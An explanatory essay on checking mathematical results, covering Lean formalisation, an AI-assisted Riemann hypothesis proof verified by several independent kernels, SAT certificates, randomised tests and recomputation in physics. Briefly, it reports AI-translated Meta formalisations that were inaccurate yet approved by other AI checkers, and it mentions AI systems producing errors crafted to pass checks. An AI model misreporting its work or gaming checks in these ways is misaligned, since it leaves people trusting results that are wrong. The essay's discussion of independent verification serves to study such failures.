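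Their account of a Meta project is more worrying, because it concerns how people translate mathematics now. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Meta reported in its paper that the project had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, looked through those formalised statements and couldn't find an accurate one. Another user found that in algebraic geometry the system seemed to have proved only what was already in Mathlib. Meta had tried to check that the translations were faithful, mostly by using other AI systems.

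### Making statements easier to check

The simplest remedy is to give people less to read. Comparator, described earlier, helps by keeping the formal statement in a separate file, so a reviewer knows which lines to read. A participant in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive suggests that these files should import nothing outside Mathlib, to provide "a clear target". lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* describes a benchmark that works similarly. People review each problem, which should need no more than about a page of definitions beyond Mathlib, and comparator checks the solutions automatically.

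OpenAI supplied comparator files with an earlier release of ten results, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. But comparator can't check whether the trusted file states what the mathematicians meant. An error in translation leads to what noze calls "a theorem that is true and off target". For example, if the trusted file mistakenly stated n ≥ c, comparator would enforce the wrong theorem.

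A statement can be short only if a trusted library already defines its concepts. The October release includes a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the primes, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to exclude them. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. Leech and colleagues conclude that there is "little room for rigging". Experts review Mathlib's definitions before accepting them, and many people then use them to prove familiar facts, so a mistake has a good chance of being noticed.

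Avigad and colleagues want a library of this quality that covers nearly all of mathematics. They expect AI to help build it, but fear that a rush to formalise everything will produce code that nobody uses. After Math, Inc. used AI to formalise the results on sphere packing in higher dimensions, the team already working on the 8-dimensional case tried to clean up the code. They decided it was easier to throw it away and start again, still with plenty of help from AI. Expert review is slow, but each definition needs it only once. If experts reviewed the sporadic groups and added them to Mathlib, every later theorem about those groups would have a shorter statement to check.

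AI systems can also compare a paper with its Lean code. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT about Lemma 8.6 and the pressure estimate, it described each mismatch in just over three minutes. They had told it where to look and that they suspected a problem, so this doesn't show how many mismatches it would find unaided. A person can confirm a reported mismatch by comparing two short passages. But if the AI system reports that everything matches, as Meta's systems often must have done, someone still has to read the definitions.

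## The Riemann hypothesis: checking 17 million lines that no one has read

The Riemann zeta function, ζ, takes a complex number s, which has a real and an imaginary part (such as 3 + 2i). When the real part of s is greater than 1, ζ(s) equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, and there is only one natural way to extend the function to every other s except 1. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that, apart from its zeros at the negative even integers, ζ(s) is zero only when the real part of s is ½.

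These zeros determine how far the primes can deviate from their expected distribution. *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, on the website plusbeauxjours, gives the example of the primes up to a million. There are 78,498 of them, and a standard formula gets within 130 of that count. The hypothesis guarantees that the error there is at most about 550, and it gives a similar guarantee for larger numbers. Testing numbers one at a time could never establish this. The same formula never falls below the true count up to 10¹⁹, but mathematicians have proved that it does near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

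### A release with no paper

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes it as a four-page note and a Lean archive in 14 parts, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, which Lean calls modules.

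The note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and many people assumed that this was why only the code was released. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge admitted a few days later that the figure was a joke. He had aimed for length because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway. Landymore puts the real length at 60,000 pages, still far too long for anyone to referee.

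The overall plan of the proof is fairly simple. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online guide to the code, divides it into one hard estimate and two familiar steps:

1. Take a certain weighted sum over the primes up to x, and subtract its expected size. The hard part is to show that suitable combinations of such sums never rise much above √x throughout certain long stretches of x, and that these stretches occur arbitrarily far out.
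2. Suppose that ζ had a zero with real part 0.7. It would make the sum swing up and down by roughly x⁰·⁷, which is far more than √x when x is large, so the sum would break the limit somewhere in one of those stretches. The same goes for any real part above ½.
3. Apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the zeros come in pairs on opposite sides of the line where the real part is ½. A zero at 0.3 would have a partner at 0.7, which step 2 has excluded. So all these zeros are on the line.

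Maier traces the hard part to Sergei Stepanov's method for counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. The method builds a polynomial that has a zero repeated m times at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so the equation has at most d/m solutions. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of using a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, to imitate a repeated zero. The chain has about √x links for a sum over the primes up to x.

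### What people checked on the first day

Anthropic had gone public the day before the announcement, and Alpöge rejects the cynical explanation of the timing in his note. But anyone with a large enough computer could test the proof, so nobody had to rely on his word or the company's.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT began the same day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published his results as they came in:

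| Check | Result | Finished on 20 November (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors | 16:43 |
| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | All accepted | About 18:17 |
| Run nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | 19:05 |
| Run con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | 21:19 |
| Compare the theorems with the trusted statements, using con-leche | All five match | 21:19 |
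| Run lean4lean on every module | All accepted | About 21:55 |

Sutherland also confirmed that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code doesn't assume any of the difficult steps as axioms. He compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte. If someone had altered Mathlib's definition of ζ, the code could have proved a theorem about a different function with the same name.

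Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default step limit but passed when Sutherland raised it. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 returned no verdict because they didn't support one type of definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche did support it.

Some of the code also skips Lean's usual front-end checks, as the false Collatz disproof did. Maier points out that this leaves the kernel as the only safeguard, which makes it more important to run several kernels, especially a verified one like con-leche.

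Other people soon got the same results. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he compiled the code at the University of Waterloo, listed the axioms, replayed every module and ran nanoda, all without errors. Volunteers also rebuilt the project in a sandbox with no network access and got exactly the same exported file. The sandbox was a precaution in case the project contained malicious code, but such code can't run once the proof has been exported.

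Claude took part in almost every stage of this work. It helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An AI agent's report that everything had passed would be weak evidence on its own. But Sutherland published logs, instructions and digital fingerprints of the files, so others could repeat the runs without Claude. Nanoda and lean4lean also existed long before this proof, and neither came from Anthropic.

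On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities issued their joint statement, which the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed. The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof and certified that it meets all four criteria in Kevin Buzzard's Xena post. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same exported file.

### The runs that took longer

According to Maier, two jobs were still unfinished on the morning of 22 November. One was running Lean's own kernel, in its default and "paranoid" versions, on the exported proof. The other was the kernel stage of the full comparator run, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for. The joint statement from the day before already lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, so the two accounts don't quite agree. The discrepancy matters little, since Lean's kernel had accepted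 every module separately on the first day.

Rubinstein's page lists a completed comparator run only for a shorter version of the proof, which appeared on 25 November. All six kernels accepted that version after five hours. The outcome of the slow runs on the original archive is less clear, but there is indirect evidence. Alpöge's theorem and earlier Lean work together imply Robin's inequality. Maier reports that this combined result passed a full comparator run, which would have had to check Alpöge's proof of the classical hypothesis too.

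Robin's inequality says that for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of its divisors is less than

e^γ · n · ln ln n,

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. For n = 10,080, for example, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,878. Mathematicians already knew that this inequality holds for every such n exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. A sceptic can therefore read a statement about divisors and logarithms, with no zeta function in it. Even if Mathlib's definition of ζ were wrong, a valid proof of Robin's inequality would still establish the hypothesis, given the existing proof on paper that the two are equivalent.

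### Reading the statement

Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is very short: for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described the project that produced this statement, well before there was a proof to check.

The condition that s is not 1 is there because ζ has no value at 1, so Lean has to give it a default one. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, which examines the statements clause by clause, explains that Mathlib's construction gives ζ(1) a value of about −0.977. Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis left out the condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. If the default value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false, because 1 would have been a zero in the wrong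 place. The value isn't 0, and Lean can prove that the versions with and without the condition are equivalent, though someone first had to think of the question.

The generalised Riemann hypothesis has had less scrutiny. It concerns Dirichlet L-functions, which are formed by multiplying the terms of the zeta sum by a repeating pattern of numbers and are used to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, …. Mathlib defines these functions, but the statements about their zeros came with Alpöge's release. The joint statement certifies only the classical hypothesis by name. A reader who wants to rely on the generalised version has three more short statements to check.

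One of them says that if an L-function is zero at s, and the real part of s is greater than 0 and less than 1, then that real part is ½. To see why "greater than 0" matters, leave the even terms out of the zeta sum:

1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + 1/7ˢ + … = (1 − 1/2ˢ) ζ(s).

This is a Dirichlet L-function, and it is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1. One solution is s = 2πi/ln 2, or about 9.06i, whose real part is 0. If the condition had been "at least 0", this zero would have been a counterexample to the formal statement. Artificial Wasteland proves in Lean, using only Mathlib, that the strict inequality excludes genuine zeros of this kind.

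A mistake in the upper limit could have been worse. If someone had typed "less than 0" instead of "less than 1", no number would satisfy both conditions, so the statement would be true of every function and a one-line proof would pass every kernel. The actual statement has the correct limits, and the whole set of statements is about 20 lines long, so a mathematician who knows some Lean can check it in one sitting.

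Readers also have to check which functions the statements cover. Mathematicians often use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a claim about much larger families of functions, such as Dedekind zeta functions and automorphic L-functions. Alpöge's release doesn't cover these, so a published theorem that assumes the hypothesis for them is still conditional.

### Accepting a proof before understanding it

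In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three new results by how well people have "digested" them. All three involve Alpöge, AI systems and a Lean proof.

The top-ranked result is a proof that a fluid without friction can develop a singularity in finite time even when no outside force acts on it, and it has a paper written for people. The second is a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Tao finds that paper technically readable and its strategy broadly clear, but thinks it needs more work to become a proper, professionally written proof. The Riemann proof is last because it exists only as Lean code. He expects digesting it to take some time, but sees an advantage in having a human author whom mathematicians can ask.

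Maier reports that Alpöge admits he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument, and that nobody can currently explain it from start to finish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge had guided the work until two existing ideas could be combined, and was then increasingly in awe of what Claude did with them.

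The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that someone at a dinner asked him whether a proof was still several years away, and that he heard about this one the next morning. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Aaronson expected the proof to stand because a Lean check is the strongest available, but thought it would take years to distil the ideas. According to Torres, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

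This seems right, and for many purposes it is good enough. Maier says that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can now drop that assumption from the results that need only the versions Alpöge proved, without knowing how the proof works. But they can't adapt an argument to other functions without knowing which parts of it depend on special properties of the ones it covers. Alpöge expects the method to extend further, and checking the existing proof with a kernel does little to show whether he is right.

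### A proof written for people

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo claims to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis by a different route. Masullo wrote it without AI. According to Torres, the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months, and Vakil posted it a year earlier than planned. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had contacted him about problems they had found in the proof with the help of different AI models. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo considers the draft far from ready.

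The problems may be repairable, as the gap in the original proof of the Kepler conjecture was. But for now mathematicians can rely on Alpöge's theorem, most of whose proof they can't follow, and not on Masullo's, even though they can follow his ideas and argue about them.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge predicted in the note that others would simplify the proof massively, and "likely immediately". Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a rewritten version produced with Claude. According to Rubinstein, it has about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a more readable one. The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original and not much longer than Gonthier's formal proof of the four colour theorem. At one line per second, a person could read it in about 21 hours.

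The five theorems have the same wording in both versions, but the new version uses a more recent Mathlib. According to Artificial Wasteland, Sutherland compared the two libraries and found some differences in lower-level definitions, but hasn't formally checked that the two versions of the statements are equivalent. The website's tests of the statements passed with both libraries, which makes an important difference unlikely. Because Sernau's team started from Alpöge's proof, their proof isn't an independent confirmation of the mathematics, but it is much easier to check and study.

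Shortening the code doesn't explain the proof, and the explanations are still at an early stage. In the interactive map, a program labels each module of the original by its area of mathematics, but the labels agree with a language model's classification only about half the time. Rubinstein has gone further by writing a guide to the classical case with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. It shows in ordinary mathematical language how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality and some further estimates, which it proves using the existing literature. But it only reduces the main inequality to 13 numbered hypotheses, and doesn't prove any of them outright. Because the Lean code has verified the whole argument, Rubinstein can use the guide to study one part at a time without worrying that the proof will fail, though his translation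 could still contain mistakes.

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. According to plusbeauxjours, the prize can be awarded only after two years have passed since publication. Alpöge plans a proper write-up, and the two years presumably won't start until he or someone else publishes one.

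## Certificates and random tests: answers that are cheaper to check than to find

Checking the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis requires a powerful computer and a trusted kernel. Other claims come with evidence that is far easier to check, such as the two factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 that Frank Nelson Cole found in 1903. Volunteers in the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), who look for primes of the form 2ᵖ − 1, have found more extreme examples. According to GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy*, a 45-digit number divides 2¹⁷⁵⁰⁴¹⁴¹ − 1, which has more than five million digits.

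Anyone can check such a factor without writing out the larger number. For example, confirming that 47 divides 2²³ − 1 requires only the remainders after division by 47. For 2¹¹, which is 2,048, the remainder is 27. Squaring gives 2²², and 27² = 729 leaves 24. Doubling gives 2²³, and 2 × 24 = 48 leaves 1. So 2²³ − 1 leaves 0, and 47 divides it. Each squaring doubles the exponent, so even an exponent of 17.5 million takes only 24 squarings. Nobody knows a comparably fast way to find factors.

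### A counterexample that fits in a social media post

The Jacobian conjecture, stated in its current form in 1939, concerns polynomial maps. In three dimensions, such a map takes a point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant, calculated from the slopes of these polynomials, measures how much the map stretches space near each point. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, another map reverses the first one nearby. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, a single polynomial map reverses the first one everywhere.

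Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample on 19 July 2026, four months before his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had found it with Claude Fable 5, which worked on the problem during the football World Cup final. The three new coordinates are:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
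- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To confirm that this is a counterexample, a reader has to check two things. The first is that no map can reverse it:

1. Start from the point (0, 0, −1/4). Almost every term is zero, and the new point is (−1/4, 0, 0).
2. Now start from (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.
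3. Both points end up in the same place, so no map can send them both back where they came from.

The second is that the determinant is constant. Checking this means working out nine slopes, combining them by a standard formula and multiplying everything out, after which every term cancels except −2. This is tedious by hand but routine for algebra software, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes Mathematica code for it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified both parts in Isabelle almost immediately. They also proved that adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional conjecture is still open.

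Finding the map was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, Terence Tao gives a formula for the number of non-constant terms that the determinant of a map of this degree could have. The formula gives 1,329, and all of these terms have to vanish. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so the map's three polynomials have at most 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed.

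The arithmetic doesn't explain why such a map exists. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said it would be nice "to be able to tell a story". Tao's post, two days after the announcement, provides much of that story. With some restrictions and a change of coordinates, the map multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to split it into a linear part and a quadratic part, and the map sends three points to the same place. Gao's *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) credits David Speyer with a geometric explanation from the same week and uses it to construct new counterexamples. Van den Essen's *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) had appeared by September.

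### When the answer is that nothing exists

Certifying that something doesn't exist is usually harder. Suppose we want to split the whole numbers from 1 to n into two groups so that neither group contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that this is possible for n = 7,824 but not for 7,825. The certificate for 7,824 is a list of which numbers go in which group, and a computer can check it in a second. No such list exists for 7,825, so a proof has to rule out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways of splitting the numbers, a 2,356-digit total.

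Some claims of this kind have short certificates. For example, a list of multipliers is enough for the linear programs in the proof of the Kepler conjecture. But most complexity theorists believe that no method can provide a short certificate for every such claim.

Heule and colleagues used a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of logical constraints. Each number has a variable that is true if the number is in the first group. The triple 3, 4, 5 gives two constraints: at least one of its variables is true, and at least one is false.

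The solver tries out values until it reaches a dead end. It then works out a new constraint that will keep it away from similar dead ends, and writes this constraint in a log. Take a tiny problem with four constraints:

- A or B
- A or not B
- not A or B
- not A or not B

Here the log needs only two lines. The first is "A". To check it, a program sets A to false. The first constraint then forces B to be true and the second forces B to be false, which is a contradiction. So A must be true, and the program adds this to its list of constraints. The second line is the empty constraint, which nothing can satisfy. With A true, the third and fourth constraints contradict each other, so the program accepts this line too and the refutation is complete.

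The checker only has to follow forced consequences, so it can be much simpler than the solver, which needs elaborate rules for deciding what to try next. If a bug in the solver produces an unjustified line, the checker rejects it. The real log format also allows steps that don't follow from the constraints, provided they can't make a solvable problem unsolvable. For example, the two groups are interchangeable, so Heule and colleagues could put 2,520 in the first one.

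They split the problem into a million cases and solved them in about 35,000 processor-hours. Checking the logs took another 16,000 hours. The logs came to almost 200 terabytes, which was too much to share, so they published a 68-gigabyte file describing how they had split up the problem. Anyone can use it to regenerate the logs in about 13,000 hours and then check them, for a total of about 29,000 hours. That is not much less than the original search took, so the certificate's main benefit is that nobody has to trust the solver.

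The checker they used was an ordinary program that might have had bugs. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports repeating the check with a formally verified program. Other software first rewrote the logs in more detail, which expanded them to 389 terabytes. The verified checker then confirmed all million cases in 2,608 days of processor time, about five times as long as the solver had needed to regenerate the logs. The result still depended on translating the question into constraints correctly. Heule and colleagues' program for this is only 19 lines long, so a person can check it by reading it.

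They describe proofs like this one as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view, but they found part of an explanation. In every valid split of the numbers up to 7,824, one group contains both 5,180 and 5,865, and the other contains both 625 and 7,800. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², the number 7,825 can't go in either group. But it still takes a computer to show that those four numbers are always split this way.

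### Lam's problem: three searches and three different counts

A finite projective plane is a collection of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet at exactly one point. In a plane of order n, each line has n + 1 points. The smallest plane, of order 2, has seven points and seven lines. Lam's problem is whether there is a plane of order 10, which would have 111 points and 111 lines. Lam, Thiel and Swiercz finished a computer search in 1989 and found none, and an independent search in 2011 also found none. Both searches used specially written programs that produced no certificates.

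In *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020) used SAT solvers to repeat the hardest part of the 1989 search for a projective plane of order ten. Such a plane corresponds to a table with 111 rows and 111 columns, with a 1 wherever a line contains a point, and the searches filled in this table in stages. All the searches found 66 essentially different ways to fill in the first block. At the next stage, 45 cases still needed a search, and Bright and colleagues' counts differed from the 1989 counts in eight of them.

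In seven of the eight cases the 1989 count was higher, by 2,631 in total. Extra candidates only waste computing time. In the remaining case the 1989 search counted 5,958 candidates and the new one 8,040, so the old search may have skipped about 2,000 candidates, any of which could in principle have led to a plane. The overall totals, 639,624 and 639,075, differ by less than 0.1% because the discrepancies mostly cancel. The 2011 total matches neither. Nobody knows what went wrong, because the code and data from both earlier searches are no longer available.

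All three searches concluded that no plane of order ten exists, so comparing their final answers would have revealed none of this. Bright and colleagues' counts are more trustworthy because they come with certificates. The team added constraints that excluded every candidate they had found, and the solver then logged a proof that there were no others.

Bright and colleagues' main logs took up about 120 terabytes, and checking them took 33,000 processor-hours, about twice as long as solving the problem. The result still isn't a complete formal proof, because it relies on a 1974 theorem that nobody has checked in a proof assistant and on unverified scripts that generated the constraints. Bright and colleagues would like someone to verify these parts too, and note that others have already produced a formal proof for the Pythagorean triples problem.

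### Testing a product with coin tosses

A fast check sometimes exists even without a certificate, if people can accept a tiny chance of missing an error. The best-known example is a test for matrix multiplication that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the usual method takes about n³ multiplications, but multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers takes only about n². To test whether AB = C:

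1. Toss a coin n times to make a column r of 0s and 1s.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If A(Br) and Cr differ, reject C.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If somebody claims that the last number is 51, the four possible choices of r give:

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Error caught? |
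|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

A correct C always passes, and a wrong C fails at least half the time, whatever the size of the matrices. If C has an error of size d in column j of some row, then with every other coin toss fixed, changing the toss for column j from 0 to 1 changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr in that row by d, so the difference can't be zero both times. A wrong C therefore passes k independent trials with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million after 20 trials. For matrices with 10,000 rows, 20 trials take about six billion operations, while redoing the calculation takes a trillion multiplications.

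This guarantee doesn't depend on where the errors are, so it holds even if an AI system has learned to produce errors that get past checks. Casting out nines, by contrast, misses the same errors every time. But whoever produces C has to commit to it before the coin tosses, because someone who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column without being caught.

A similar test works for polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of Alpöge's map, plus 2, is a polynomial of degree at most 18. If it weren't zero everywhere, it would equal zero with probability at most 18 in a million when we chose x, y and z at random from the whole numbers up to a million.

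### How the search for primes stopped doing everything twice

When GIMPS volunteers can't find a factor of N = 2ᵖ − 1, they test it with a long calculation. The computer starts with 3 and squares it p times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by N each time. If N is prime, the last number is 9. *PRP test for Mersenne numbers* gives the example of N = 127, where p is 7. The sequence is 3, 9, 81, 84, 71, 88, 124, 9, so 127 passes. For 2,047, where p is 11, the last number is 929, so 2,047 isn't prime.

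Testing 2¹³⁶²⁷⁹⁸⁴¹ − 1, the record prime that GIMPS announced in October 2024, takes 136 million squarings of numbers with up to 41 million digits. A single hardware error spoils every later step. Before 2018, GIMPS used a similar test, and about 1.5% of its results were wrong even when the computer had reported no serious errors. Volunteers therefore ran each test again on another machine, usually about eight years later.

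Robert Gerbicz found a way to catch hardware errors during the run. The program saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. In the example with 127, saving every second number gives 3, 81, 71 and 124. Each should be the previous one squared twice, but checking them one at a time would mean repeating the whole calculation. The program multiplies them together instead:

- The last three, 81 × 71 × 124, leave a remainder of 19.
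- The first three, 3 × 81 × 71, leave 108. Squaring this twice gives 107 and then 19, which matches.

If the hardware had produced 72 instead of 71 and continued from there, the results would have been 44 and 121. Two extra squarings check all six. The check saves much more work in a real run. *On the Gerbicz error check* describes a version in which 1,000 extra squarings and some multiplications check a million steps. If the check fails, the program goes back at most a million steps instead of starting again.

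The Gerbicz check doesn't catch a faulty program or a made-up result, so GIMPS went on running every test twice. It found a replacement in a protocol from Pietrzak (2019), in *Simple Verifiable Delay Functions*. Suppose a volunteer claims that T squarings turn x into y:

1. The volunteer supplies m, the number halfway through. There are now two claims, that T/2 squarings turn x into m, and that T/2 squarings turn m into y.
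2. The checker chooses a random number s.
3. If both claims are true, T/2 squarings must also turn xˢ × m into mˢ × y. This single claim replaces the other two.
4. They repeat the procedure on the new claim.

If the original claim is false, the new one is almost certainly false too, because the volunteer had to supply m without knowing s. Each round halves the number of squarings left to check, so after eight rounds the checker has to do only about 0.4% of the original squarings. In practice, a standard scrambling function calculates s from the numbers supplied so far, so the volunteer's computer can produce the whole proof as a file without waiting for a checker to choose s.

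GIMPS adopted these proofs in 2020. It says that checking one takes less than 0.5% of the work of repeating the test, and that they will nearly double the project's output in the long run. In *An Efficient Modular Exponentiation Proof Scheme*, Li and Gallot (2022) extended the method to other types of prime and doubled the speed of a search at PrimeGrid, a similar project. The guarantee depends on certain numbers being hard to find, and a large enough quantum computer could find them.

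GIMPS still repeats the calculation when a number passes, partly because a few composite numbers pass this test too. It spent a week confirming the 2024 record with several programs on different types of hardware. Repeating the calculation adds little work overall, because almost every candidate fails.

### What a weak checker can do, and what it can't

The exchange between volunteer and checker is an interactive proof, in which a checker questions a more powerful prover that it doesn't trust. By 1990 theorists had shown that, with random questions and a modest amount of computing, a checker can verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that would take. A dishonest prover has almost no chance of getting a false answer accepted. Proposals for debate between AI systems draw on this theory.

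The result also covers claims that no solution exists. In principle, a prover could convince someone with a laptop that the numbers up to 7,825 can't be split, without sending 200 terabytes of logs. But in the standard protocol the prover has to compute a sum over every possible split, which no computer could do. A method is practical only if the prover has enough computing power to produce the evidence, and the certificate is short or comes with a fast checker.

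As with a formal proof, someone also has to specify the task precisely and correctly. In *Automation and Validation*, John D. Cook recalls looking into collision-avoidance software for Amazon's drone programme. Its developers had formally verified it, but only for objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. Cook thinks people are far more likely to prove the wrong thing than to be misled by a bug in a proof assistant.

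Even a precisely specified task may have no useful certificate. The fifth level of correction to the electron's magnetism is a definite number, but nobody knows how to certify its value with little computation, so physicists who doubt it have to calculate it again.

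## Computing it twice: five-loop electrodynamics and the problem of shared errors

An electron behaves like a tiny magnet, whose strength physicists describe by a number called g. In the simplest quantum theory of the electron, g is exactly 2. The real value is slightly larger because the electron interacts with its own electromagnetic field. Half the excess, (g − 2)/2, is called the anomalous magnetic moment. Experimenters have measured it as 1,159,652,180.59 trillionths, with an uncertainty of 0.13 trillionths.

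Quantum electrodynamics (QED), the theory of light and electric charge, predicts this number as a series:

(g − 2)/2 = C₁(α/π) + C₂(α/π)² + C₃(α/π)³ + C₄(α/π)⁴ + C₅(α/π)⁵ + …

The fine-structure constant α, about 1/137, measures the strength of electromagnetism. Since α/π is about 0.0023, each of the first five terms is more than a hundred times smaller than the one before it.

| Loops | Diagrams | Coefficient | Contribution (trillionths) |
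|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1,161,409,733 |
| 2 | 7 | −0.328479 | −1,772,305 |
| 3 | 72 | 1.181241 | 14,804 |
| 4 | 891 | −1.912246 | −55.7 |
| 5 | 12,672 | about 5.9 | 0.4 |

Heavier particles and other forces add a few trillionths. The five-loop term is about three times the uncertainty of the measurement, so a large error in that term could spoil the comparison between theory and experiment.

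Each coefficient is a sum of integrals, and each integral is represented by a Feynman diagram. The diagram shows one way for an electron in a magnetic field to emit and reabsorb photons. Physicists also call the five-loop term the tenth-order term, because it contains ten factors of the electron's charge.

A five-loop integral can have 13 variables. A grid with ten points in each direction would need ten trillion points, so physicists use the Monte Carlo method, which averages the function's values at random points. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of points, so halving the error takes four times as many points. Many diagrams are infinite on their own, and the programs have to subtract matching infinities before they integrate. The function that remains can have steep spikes where very large numbers almost cancel, and ordinary computer arithmetic may not keep enough digits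 to calculate the difference accurately.

Recomputation had already corrected this series once. The first two-loop calculation contained an error, and two physicists independently published the right value in 1957.

### The five-loop dispute

Toichiro Kinoshita of Cornell University and his colleagues published the first full value of the five-loop coefficient in 2012. The hardest part, which they called Set V, consists of the 6,354 diagrams with no closed electron loop. Each group of nine diagrams that differ only in where the magnetic field acts can share one integral, which leaves 706 integrals. Many of these are mirror images of each other, so 389 are enough.

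The group later recalculated all 389 integrals with a different choice of variables, as Aoyama, Kinoshita and Nio report in *Revised and Improved Value of the QED Tenth-Order Electron Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2018). Set V came to 7.791 ± 0.264, down from 8.723 ± 0.336. The change was about twice its uncertainty, small enough to be mistaken for a chance fluctuation. But almost all of it came from one integral, X024, which had moved from −6.09 to −7.35, about 45 times its uncertainty. The old program had assigned the variables in X024 incorrectly. By 2019 the group's value for Set V was 7.668 ± 0.159.

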